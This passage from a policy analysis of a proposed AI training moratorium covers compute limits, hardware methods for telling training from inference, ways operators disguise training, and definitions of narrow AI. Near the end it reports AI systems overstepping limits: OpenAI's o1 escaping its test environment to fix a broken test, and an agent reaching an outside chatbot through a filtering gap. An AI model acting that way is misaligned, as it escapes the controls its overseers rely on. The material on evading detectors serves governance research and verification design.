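The Commission's one-third figure would be a poor basis for that allowance. The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat developers of large and small models equally. A moratorium has more reason to restrict large models, yet this rule would give a model trained with 10^25 FLOP an allowance of 3.3×10^24 FLOP, more than three times what the MIRI draft permits for an entirely new model. The figure also applies only to outside companies. The Commission treats the original provider's later work as part of the same model, so copying both rules could give outside companies more freedom than the original developer.

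Whether rollouts count makes a large difference at high values of *k*. The next table assumes the MIRI post-training ceiling and a model with 100 billion active parameters.

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tokens allowed if rollouts count | 125 billion | 45 billion |
| Trained tokens allowed if only updates count | 167 billion | 167 billion |
| Actual compute if only updates count | 1.3×10^23 FLOP | 3.7×10^23 FLOP |

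The MIRI definition covers reinforcement learning as a process but doesn't mention rollouts separately. The Commission's rule on synthetic data suggests that they should count. Under that rule, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count because the selection depended on them. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions of a model, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That argument is weaker for discarded rollouts, because choosing the best attempt requires comparing it with the others, and many methods also learn from the failures. A moratorium should therefore count all rollouts.

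A rule that counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data has to distinguish that compute from ordinary use. A 100-billion-parameter model that writes 5 trillion tokens for customers performs 10^24 FLOP of lawful inference. If its developer later trained a model on those conversations, a literal reading of the Commission's rule on non-public synthetic data would add all 10^24 FLOP to that model's training total. Drafters could count only the compute used to generate text for training, but enforcing that would require evidence of why the text was generated.

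Repeated updates can together exceed the compute limit for a single run, even when nobody is deliberately splitting one. A weekly update of 5×10^21 FLOP, enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 8 billion tokens, stays below the MIRI reporting threshold. A year of such updates totals 2.6×10^23 FLOP, well over the ceiling for a single post-training run. The Commission's approach of tracking a provider's compute throughout a model's life would catch this, but the Frontier Model Forum's proposal to report only the best variant of each foundation model every six months might miss it.

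A developer that has used up a lifetime limit can no longer repair the model through training. One solution is a lifetime limit for improvements and a small annual allowance for fixes. At 10^22 FLOP a year, the allowance would cover more than 160 security fixes of the size described above, and ten years of full use would add no more than the MIRI draft allows in a single post-training run. Developers would still have an incentive to label improvements as fixes, so inspectors would need to compare the model's abilities before and after each fix.

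## Telling permitted inference from prohibited training on monitored chips

The limits in the previous section depend on figures that the developer reports. Inspectors have to check those figures on chips they don't own, whose owner may be lying, and preferably without reading the company's code or its users' conversations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably tell training from inference by the traces each leaves on the hardware. Researchers have since made good progress, mostly on small numbers of chips. The MIRI draft permits some training, however, so an inspector who recognises training must still find out how much of it took place.

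Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sort the methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors could use the human methods with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until researchers have done much more work on them. For the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and add tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips later.

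### What an inspector can observe

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model. Each group of chips processes a share of the data and uses it to calculate gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's weights. The groups then exchange and average their gradients, update the weights and start the next step. Chips that serve users don't need to calculate or exchange gradients or update weights.

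| Measurement | Large training run | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between groups of chips | A correction for every weight, at each step | Little beyond prompts and answers |
| Memory | Weights, gradients and records that guide the updates | Weights and the conversations in progress |
| Power | High, with regular dips | Usually lower, and irregular |
| Timing | A repeating cycle, often about a second long | Depends on when requests arrive |
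| Data entering and leaving the building | Training data in, finished weights out | Prompts in, answers out |

Power dips during training for two reasons. First, chips draw about 30% less power while they exchange gradients than while they calculate, according to the published measurements that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use for their simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Second, each chip draws less power during the weight update than during the calculations before it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) attributes this to memory speed, which probably limits the update. Inference involves neither gradient exchange nor weight updates, and the power draw of a server that adds and drops requests at every step has no steady rhythm.

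Reinforcement learning weakens these signals because its rollouts look like any other inference. Low-communication training also weakens them, because groups of chips work separately for longer before they exchange results, which reduces the traffic and makes its rhythm harder to find.

### Slow connections between groups of chips

Training moves so much more data between chips than inference does that inspectors could restrict training by physically limiting bandwidth. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), suggests dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips. Chips within a pod would stay connected at full speed, while special network equipment between pods would let through enough data for prompts and answers but far too little for the gradients exchanged in training.

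They calculate an example limit from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and public weights:

1. Each training step produces one gradient per parameter. At 16 bits each, that is about 810 gigabytes, which each pod has to send and receive.
2. A step takes about 6.2 seconds, so training needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
3. For inference, a pod can read roughly 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that takes 85 kilobytes per second.
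4. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

Low-communication training narrows the gap between training and inference traffic. Scher and Thiergart assume that it could reduce training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes per second, which is still about 150 times what inference needs. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, at which even this kind of training would take about 100 times as long. This limit is illustrative, and inspectors would have to lower it as training methods improve.

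With such a limit in place, inspectors know without access to code, weights or data that the pods can't cooperate efficiently on one large model. They still have to trust the network equipment and rule out hidden connections, which would take random inspections, cameras and perhaps shielding against radio signals. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and estimate that development would take less than two years.

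Limiting how fast data can enter a pod would probably have little effect on text services, but loading Llama at the limited speed would take about 75 days. Operators would therefore need a switch that restores full speed for a short time, perhaps every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to supervise those periods closely. Services that generate images or video might not work at all without an exception. The equipment that limits the speed is also easy to remove, so it adds little to breakout time.

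The bigger problem for the MIRI draft is that a pod can still train a model by itself. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues used for clusters of 16 chips, 128 H100s would reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in about nine days and the general ceiling of 10^24 in three months. The bandwidth limit would stop a frontier run, but not every run that the draft forbids. Smaller pods would help, though they would make inference less efficient. The limit also does little to prevent the rollout stage of reinforcement learning, because rollouts are text and use no more bandwidth than other answers. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method could become much less effective if generating training data came to account for most of the compute used in training.

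### Recognising training from power and performance readings

Inspectors could measure what the chips do instead of restricting them, and use a program called a classifier to sort the measurements into training and other work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites classifiers that told ten AI model architectures apart with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. However, nobody running those jobs was trying to hide anything, and telling architectures apart is a different task from telling training from inference.

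Three studies from 2026 examine how to tell inference from training, each with a different instrument. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole facility.

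| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 |
| Chips | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips together | One Nvidia H200 | None; simulated data |
| Sample | 1,404 runs: 867 training, 352 inference, 185 other | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 200 five-minute traces with a large training run and 200 without, for each setting |
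| Result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen | At least 96% of training traces detected |
| Errors | Missed 1.1% of training; flagged 3.06% of other work | F1 score of 0.955 | Flagged 1% of lawful traces, by design |

The F1 score combines misses and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. Gargiulo and Kulp averaged it over training, inference and non-AI work with equal weight, so that the largest group didn't dominate.

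Rahman and Tajdari have the broadest evidence. When they trained the classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised work, so inspectors might not need a new classifier for every new chip model. Taking the readings does not slow the chips. But the operator controls the software that reports them and could forge them. The method therefore needs chips that produce tamper-resistant, digitally signed readings, and nobody has yet shown that current chips can do this securely when a state is trying to cheat.

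A probe that the inspector owns avoids this problem, but it requires physical access and probably a permanent presence on site, and covering every chip would take millions of devices. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also arranged the recordings so that each training trace contained at least one complete weight update, whereas a random five-second sample of a large run might contain none.

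The facility meter is the cheapest and least intrusive instrument. It needs only two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Kimpson and colleagues' detector finds a rhythm in the power supply and tracks it as it drifts, which can happen when one slow chip delays the whole run. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of training traces when the rhythm was steady but only 23% under moderate drift.

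These results come entirely from simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements to check their model of inference against. In their main test, the hidden training run used 90% of the facility's peak computing power, so we can conclude little from the results about a small run in a large data centre. Their detector searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a step of Llama's training took 6.2 seconds, so inspectors would need to extend the search to slower cycles, which is possible but requires longer stretches of data. The meter also has to be close enough to the chips that equipment for smoothing the facility's demand on the grid doesn't hide the cycles.

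All three teams also disguised training as other work, and some disguises made it much harder to detect. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when it had no examples of them. But disguises usually make training less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, they reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept the slowdown.

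Neither hardware study lists reinforcement learning as a separate category. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning is the kind of training that most resembles inference and the kind a company with a finished model would most want to continue.

Scher and Thiergart propose a way to make classifiers more reliable. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips are running, say, a particular Llama model for customers, and would record the chips' power use at the same time as a signature of that workload. They would then lose access to the code and only check that the power use still matches the signature. Many chips run the same few popular models, so a small number of signatures could cover a large share of chips. It isn't yet clear how much a signature changes when the operator uses a different number of chips or updates the software.

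### How many alarms would be false

Because almost all jobs on monitored chips would be lawful, even a false-positive rate of a few percent can make most alarms false. Suppose inspectors apply Rahman and Tajdari's classifier once to each of 10,000 lawful jobs and 10 prohibited training runs. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it would flag about 306 lawful jobs. It would probably also flag nine or all 10 of the prohibited runs, so only about 3% of the alarms would be real.

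In the study itself, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, but there 62% of the runs were training.

The classifier judges 30 seconds of activity at a time, so assuming one check per job is optimistic. A ten-hour job contains 1,200 such periods, and at the same rate about 37 of them would set off an alarm. Inspectors therefore have to combine many readings before they act. Kimpson and colleagues do this with a running score that rises when successive five-minute windows look like training. In 2,000 simulated days of lawful operation, this method raised three false alarms.

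Combining readings works well against random errors but helps little when lawful work resembles training all day. Kimpson and colleagues' examples include bulk evaluations and servers that only process incoming prompts. The chip's own power management can also produce a rhythm. The researchers suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each facility, as physicists do when searching for gravitational waves.

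A second, different method would remove many of the remaining false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of lawful jobs, and its errors were independent of the first method's, the 306 false alarms would shrink to about three. In practice the errors would overlap, since both methods can misclassify a bulk evaluation as training.

A classifier may also flag lawful training. Under the MIRI draft, a hospital may fine-tune a model with 10^21 FLOP without asking anyone. A classifier that flags this run would correctly identify it as training, but the run would not be a violation. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also flag permitted training and can't determine the size of a training run. Operators could reduce the problem by keeping all lawful training in separate, declared facilities, so that any training elsewhere would be suspicious.

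An alarm should therefore lead to an inquiry, not a punishment. Baker and colleagues describe inspectors asking for clarification, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks, and only later demanding that the cluster be temporarily halted. This order matters a great deal to users because they lose service when the cluster is halted.

### Network taps and random recomputation

Sensors can suggest that an operator's account is false, but they can't confirm that it is true. For that, Baker and colleagues combine records from network taps with recomputation in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides have secured. The procedure could work as follows:

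1. The operator declares which jobs its chips ran, with the model, inputs and outputs of each.
2. Taps record a random sample of the data that the chips exchange.
3. Inspectors choose some of the declared jobs at random, after the operator can no longer change the declaration.
4. The trusted cluster runs those jobs again and compares the results with the declaration and the taps' records.
5. Inspectors add up the computation in the declared jobs and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

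Random checks can be efficient. If 1% of declared jobs are false and recomputation always exposes a false one, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so the comparison between recomputed and recorded results has to allow for small differences, but not so much that a false record passes.

The fifth step, in which inspectors estimate how much computation the chips could have done, is the weak one. Baker and colleagues think that methods that observe chips from outside are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a considerable margin of error. Suppose inspectors can't account for 5% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s. That is the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days on MIRI's assumptions. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee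 thousands of chips over several months, but MIRI's ceilings are low enough that a violation could be much smaller than this.

How much a network tap reveals depends on its location. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device at the edge of a data centre that captures all traffic between the servers and the outside world. This would make it difficult to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but wouldn't directly prevent the training. Inspectors need taps on the internal network to see the training itself. The most complete version of these internal taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment next to the chips. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

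Both sides would have to trust the taps, and the inspectors would have to trust the cluster that analyses the data. The cost would depend on the number of devices, from one per server rack, with larger errors, to one per chip. Baker and colleagues count both the taps and the analysis among the unsolved problems.

### Training records that inspectors can check

A moratorium with thresholds also needs a way to confirm that a declared training run stayed below them. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was the first detailed proposal. In his scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, and the developer keeps a transcript detailed enough to show how training produced those weights. Inspectors also track the supply of chips so that nobody can assemble a large untracked cluster.

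To check a transcript, inspectors start from a snapshot and repeat a short, randomly chosen part of the training with the declared data and code. If the declaration is true, the result should approximately match the next snapshot. They can then calculate the compute for the whole run and confirm that the developer used only approved methods. Since they repeat only parts of the training, the check takes much less compute than the original run.

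Checking a training transcript is the only method here that establishes what a training run consisted of, so it suits the runs that the MIRI draft allows only with approval. It would also suit reinforcement learning, provided the transcript includes the rollouts, because inspectors could then check whether the developer trained on them. But a true transcript of one run is not evidence that there were no others, so inspectors still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

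Verifiers also need to trust the snapshots and the cluster that repeats the training. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer might fabricate a plausible record of training that never happened, and that detecting such records is still an open research problem. Shavit himself describes an unfinished system with technical problems still to solve.

### Chips that can only run models

Checking would be easier if most chips were physically bad at training. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that run models efficiently but train them very slowly. Inspectors would then mainly need to confirm that a data centre contains only these chips and that nobody has modified them.

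Such chips don't yet exist in a sufficiently restricted form. Companies already sell chips for inference, but according to Scher and Thiergart, not all are bad enough at training. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a related idea, which is to manufacture chips in fixed sets with fast connections only within each set. This would have much the same effect as limiting bandwidth between pods, but would be harder to reverse because the restriction is part of the hardware.

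A third option is to design chips that block forbidden work. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow down unless they regularly received a digital licence, which inspectors would issue only to compliant operators. Whoever issues the licences could then disable another country's data centres, which observation alone would not allow. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring approval from several parties, or letting inspectors see the licences without being able to refuse them.

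Any of these would take years to introduce. Inspectors would have to trust the companies that design and make the chips, which is difficult if the chips come from a rival country. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Many more chips are now in use. Data centres with inference-only chips would also need access to a separate, monitored cluster for lawful training such as security fixes.

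Even perfect inference-only chips could generate rollouts and synthetic data for a training run elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become so similar that the distinction stops being a reliable boundary. That would be a problem for every method in this section, but it would be hardest to fix for inference-only chips, because inspectors can update a classifier in a day but can't change a chip's design after it is made.

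### Commercial secrets and users' conversations

A company's weights, code and training data may be worth billions of dollars, and governments may regard them as military secrets. The inspection methods differ considerably in how much of this information they expose. Bandwidth limits reveal almost nothing. Rahman and Tajdari's readings show how heavily a chip is being used but not what it is computing. Rahman and Tajdari consider this an important advantage for cloud companies whose customers expect confidentiality.

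More detailed measurements carry a greater risk of exposing secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and have reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide work among their parts. A probe that takes 10 million readings per second could therefore be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, so the probe seems to collect far more data than necessary. Inspectors could build that reduction into the probe, although someone would have to test whether the remaining signal still reveals secrets.

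Recomputation exposes the most information, because the trusted cluster needs the actual model and inputs. Baker and colleagues would divide control of the building between the inspectors and the operator. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, so that they can trust the results. The operator would supervise the computers' use and control everything that leaves the building, including data storage devices in people's pockets. The cluster would report very little, ideally just whether a job passed or failed. Baker and colleagues recommend that taps and sensors have no internet connection and use simple, open designs that both sides examine. They also recommend taking apart a random sample of the devices.

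Confidential computing could do some of this without a special building. It is a hardware feature that lets several parties submit encrypted data to a program they have all approved and receive only the agreed result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it for safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. But confidential computing depends on the security of the chip, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies in 2024.

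Users have their own interest in privacy, which companies and governments may not fully share. The device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* records only hashes, short codes calculated from the data. Inspectors can't read a conversation from its hash, but changing a single letter changes the hash, so the operator can't alter the conversation afterward without being detected. The conversation later goes into the secure cluster, where a program checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

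This protects users from the inspectors, but the company must keep their conversations until the inspectors have chosen their sample. A service that promises to delete medical or legal questions immediately would have to change that promise to take part. The agreement could limit how long conversations are kept by requiring inspectors to choose the sample within a few days and the company to then delete everything else.

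## Narrow and scientific AI

Most supporters of a moratorium want to halt the advance of general-purpose models but keep narrow AI, such as systems that forecast the weather or predict the structure of a protein. A protein model and a chatbot train in much the same way, so measuring power use doesn't show which is being trained. People also disagree about what makes a system narrow. A loose definition could exempt a general-purpose model presented as scientific, while a strict one could stop work unrelated to superintelligence.

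The MIRI draft lets anyone train a model for any purpose below 10^22 FLOP, so this dispute doesn't affect most small projects. Narrowness matters when a developer wants to exceed the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, get easier approval below it, or develop new training methods.

### Five definitions

| A system is narrow if | Wrongly permits | Wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| it learns from one field's data | A model trained only on computer code that excels at hacking | A medical model that must also read ordinary English |
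| it can do only a few kinds of task | A model whose wider abilities the testers missed | A weak chatbot that does many things badly |
| its developer intends it for one purpose | A general model sold as a medical one | A small research model with no product in view |
| it gives information and leaves action to people | An extremely capable general model that answers questions | A self-driving car |
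| it takes little compute to train | A small model distilled from a frontier model | A large model of DNA |

**Training data** is the easiest of these to inspect, since the MIRI draft already requires developers to show inspectors the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but mixed datasets are harder to handle. Suppose a rule exempts models trained primarily on biological data, and a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of DNA and 4 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The model qualifies, but training on the text alone takes 2.4×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the MIRI ceiling. Capping ordinary text at, say, 1% of the data would close this gap but would also block models that learn from DNA and scientific papers together.

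Defining narrow AI by its range of abilities comes closer to the actual concern. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes narrow AI as AI trained for a particular task or small set of tasks, with a scope as predictable as conventional software's. A chess program may find unexpected moves, but it will only play chess.

It is hard to count the tasks an AI system performs. Aguirre classifies AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as narrow. He classifies the same company's MuZero, known for playing games, as general-purpose, but someone who regards game-playing as one task would call it narrow. He also rejects the argument that a language model is narrow because it learns only to predict words. In his view, predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting model is general. Like any capability test, counting tasks also comes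 too late to determine whether a training run is legal.

**Intended use** is known in advance, but only to the developer, who can falsely declare a purpose such as medical research. A declared purpose is more useful as a condition of an exemption, because a government can punish a company that later sells the model for something else. It cannot enforce that condition in the same way against strangers who download the weights.

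A model's autonomy depends heavily on the software around it. A developer can train a model that only answers questions, and a customer can then write a short program that carries out the answers and reports the results back to the model. A model that was only a tool when inspected could therefore become an agent a day later without any change to its weights.

**Compute** measures size and not breadth. Some scientific models are now larger than the MIRI draft allows.

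### Aguirre's distinction between tools and AGI

Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, combines three of these ideas. He assesses a system's autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would prohibit systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, which he calls full AGI (artificial general intelligence).

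*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay on the Keep The Future Human website, describes the AI systems that would remain. The least worrying have only one of three properties: autonomy, generality or high capability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre expects that managing them will take major effort.

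A self-driving car can be acceptable even though it acts by itself, because it only drives. A definition based on autonomy alone would prohibit it.

Aguirre's "Tool AI" covers much more than narrow AI. It includes general systems at human level, and very capable systems that only answer questions, as long as people keep meaningful control. He also allows composite systems that combine several AI models with ordinary programs. None of the parts would come close to AGI, but the whole could be general and highly capable. An inspector who approved each part separately would therefore not have assessed the system that people use.

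For systems that act by themselves, Aguirre asks for a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A self-driving company can come fairly close by counting accidents per million kilometres, but the developer of a general agent can't, because nobody can list the situations the agent will meet. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide this guarantee, but they currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties.

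His framework explains well why one system is more dangerous than another, but it would make a poor legal threshold because he offers no units for autonomy or generality and acknowledges that his categories are points on a continuous scale. He is also much more permissive than MIRI. He thinks people can probably manage tools comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025, when even the two-year-old GPT-4 was far above the MIRI ceiling. A reviewing body could use his three properties to decide individual cases, but developers would still need a numerical threshold to know when to apply.

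### MIRI's exception for specific applications

Scher and colleagues rely on both intended use and ability. In their draft, research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Their examples are medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

A separate article covers training, so a drug-discovery team whose research the draft encourages still needs an exemption to train a model above 10^24 FLOP. The draft calls this exemption a carveout. The head of the technical body can grant one for activities deemed safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but either the United States or China can veto it. A carveout can also create a presumption of approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would otherwise need case-by-case consent.

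The condition about general capabilities has to apply to methods as well as finished models, because a method developed for a narrow application may also be useful in general models. For example, Evo 2, a model of DNA, uses an architecture called StripedHyena 2, which mixes convolution, an operation that combines nearby parts of a sequence, with the attention mechanism found in most language models. According to *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Unravel the Mystery of Life* (2025), a review of language-model methods in biology, this lets Evo 2 process up to a million nucleotides, the letters of DNA, at once. A more efficient way of processing long sequences could also improve a language model.

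The draft deals with such overlaps in two ways. Researchers can ask its research-control division whether a project is restricted, and the United States and China can place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, even for a narrow model. A genomics laboratory would therefore need approval for a new architecture before using it above that threshold.

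### Six systems

The next table applies the five definitions to six kinds of system. A weather model learns from records of past weather. A robot foundation model is a single model meant to control robots in many tasks, and developers often build it on a model already trained on images and text. For simplicity, the table assumes that the last three systems start from a general model.

| System | Data | Abilities | Intended use | Autonomy | Compute |
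|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Weather model | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Usually narrow |
| Self-driving system | Usually narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Not narrow | Varies |
| Robot foundation model | Not narrow | Not narrow | Disputed | Not narrow | Depends on whether the general model counts |
| Theorem prover built on a language model | Not narrow | Disputed | Narrow | Narrow | Depends on whether the general model counts |
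| General model fine-tuned for chemistry | Not narrow | Not narrow | Narrow | Narrow, unless it controls a laboratory | Depends on whether the general model counts |

AlphaFold and the weather model are easy cases. The self-driving system is nearly as easy, provided the drafters don't make autonomy decisive.

Robot foundation models don't fit well into the category of "robotics for specific tasks", which the MIRI draft encourages, because they are meant to avoid the need to train a new system for each task. A version that only sorts parcels could qualify, but the foundation model it was built from probably would not.

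Training a theorem prover can be risky even though its output, a formal proof that an ordinary program can check, looks harmless. Aguirre notes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 became dramatically better at science, mathematics and programming after their developers trained them to reason at length before answering. A company could train a model on millions of proofs, truthfully describe it as a mathematics tool, and end up with a better general reasoner. Reviewers would have to test the prover on unrelated tasks before and after this training.

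Fine-tuning a general-purpose model for chemistry usually leaves its other skills in place. The resulting model can probably still write software and plan a journey, so it isn't narrow even if it is labeled that way. It could still be lawful, because this kind of fine-tuning can fit within the MIRI draft's limits on post-training.

Drafters could therefore treat anything built on a general model as a general model and let it use the ordinary post-training allowance. Exemptions for narrow AI would go to models that are trained from scratch on one kind of data and then tested for their abilities. Under this rule a hospital could still adapt a chatbot, but a company couldn't get a larger allowance by labelling its chatbot as medical AI. The rule is too strict for a robot model that needs more than 10^23 FLOP of further training, and its developer would have to argue for an individual exemption.

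### ESM3 and Evo 2 under a limit of 10^24 FLOP

Aguirre writes that models for scientific prediction are well within the limits he has in mind. AlphaFold is also well within MIRI's limits, but two newer biological models are not.

The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins, and the model can design new proteins. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters, and the company reported using 1.07×10^24 FLOP to train it.

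Evo 2 learned from about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, drawn from more than 128,000 genomes across all domains of life, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. Each nucleotide is one token, so the usual formula gives

6 × (4×10^10) × (9.3×10^12) ≈ 2.2×10^24 FLOP.

| | ESM3 | Evo 2 |
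|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.07×10^24 FLOP | About 2.2×10^24 FLOP |
| Compared with MIRI's ceiling | 7% over | 2.2 times the ceiling |
| Data test | Narrow | Narrow |
| Abilities test | Narrow | Narrow |
| Training it again under the MIRI draft | Needs an exemption | Needs an exemption |

ESM3 exceeds the limit by less than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in compute estimates. Its developer could have stayed under the limit by training for slightly less time, probably with little loss in performance. Evo 2 would need larger cuts. It would have to shrink from 40 billion parameters to at most about 18 billion, or keep its size and train on at most 4.2 trillion nucleotides, less than half the original amount.

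Both models already exist, so biologists could keep using them under a moratorium on training. The post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would let a laboratory train the large version of Evo 2 on about another 400 billion nucleotides, ample for most specialised uses. The moratorium would mainly affect their successors. If the next genome model needs ten times the compute of Evo 2, no adjustment will bring it below 10^24 FLOP, and its developers will have to apply for approval of a large scientific run.

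A blanket exemption for biological data would remove the need for an application, but also end oversight of the narrow models with the clearest potential for harm.

### Whether tools remain tools

An exemption for narrow tools is stable only if the tools stay narrow. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will be under constant pressure to become agents. He uses a distinction introduced in 2011 by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool calculates the best action and shows it to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

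Branwen's economic argument is that people slow programs down. If human review takes up half the time a trading program needs for a decision, improving the program can at most double its speed, but removing the human can increase it further. People may also stop adding anything useful. In a form of chess that lets players consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, human mistakes decided more of the games, and by about 2007 players could win by exploiting an opponent's mouse slip.

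Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so he argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

The economic argument for letting a model work without a human is much stronger in some sciences than in others. A model can rank a million possible drugs in an afternoon, but testing one of them in people takes years, so removing the chemist who reads the ranking would save almost no time. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result within seconds, so the human quickly becomes the slowest part of the process. A chemistry model connected to an automated laboratory falls between these cases, and letting it choose its own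 experiments would be useful. Connecting the model to the laboratory may require no training, so a limit on training might not prevent it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more broadly that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. More recently, in September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering. Both were general models that had learned to finish difficult tasks, so they provide little reason to think that a larger AlphaFold would start making plans.

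The best-known alternative view is Drexler's. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design or medical advice, each with a bounded task. The collection as a whole could be as general as any AGI without a single agent pursuing goals across all the services. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler said that agents are useful products in this picture but not central to it. He also notes that a system can apply a skill without continuing to learn, so its operators can test it and then leave it unchanged.

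AlphaFold and Evo 2 fit Drexler's description well. Evo 2 was trained to predict the next nucleotide, and it produces output only when a biologist queries it. Both models are useful without being turned into agents. In mathematics, however, the recent trend supports Branwen's view. Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

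Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models turned out to be one general technology that can provide many of them. He now thinks that general agents may be easier to build than he once believed, though he still sees no good reason to prefer them. Many future services will therefore be narrow in use but rest on a general model. Under a training moratorium, developers can keep building such services on existing models, but training a better general model would still be unlawful even if all its planned uses were narrow.

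He also includes AI development among the services he describes, and argues that AI can speed up its own improvement without any agent being involved. One tool could write training code, another could generate data, and a third could tune the settings. Each would pass most tests of narrowness, but together they could help produce a forbidden model. Drafters should therefore never count AI development as a permitted application, however narrow the tool. The MIRI draft reaches a similar result through its restrictions on research.

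### Biological models and the 2023 executive order

Aguirre compares an AI tool to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. It won't attack anyone by itself, but it can still do a great deal of damage. His main example is chemical weapons. A rich criminal could already hire chemists to design a chemical weapon, but would need enough money and chemists willing to take part. A sufficiently capable tool would remove both obstacles.

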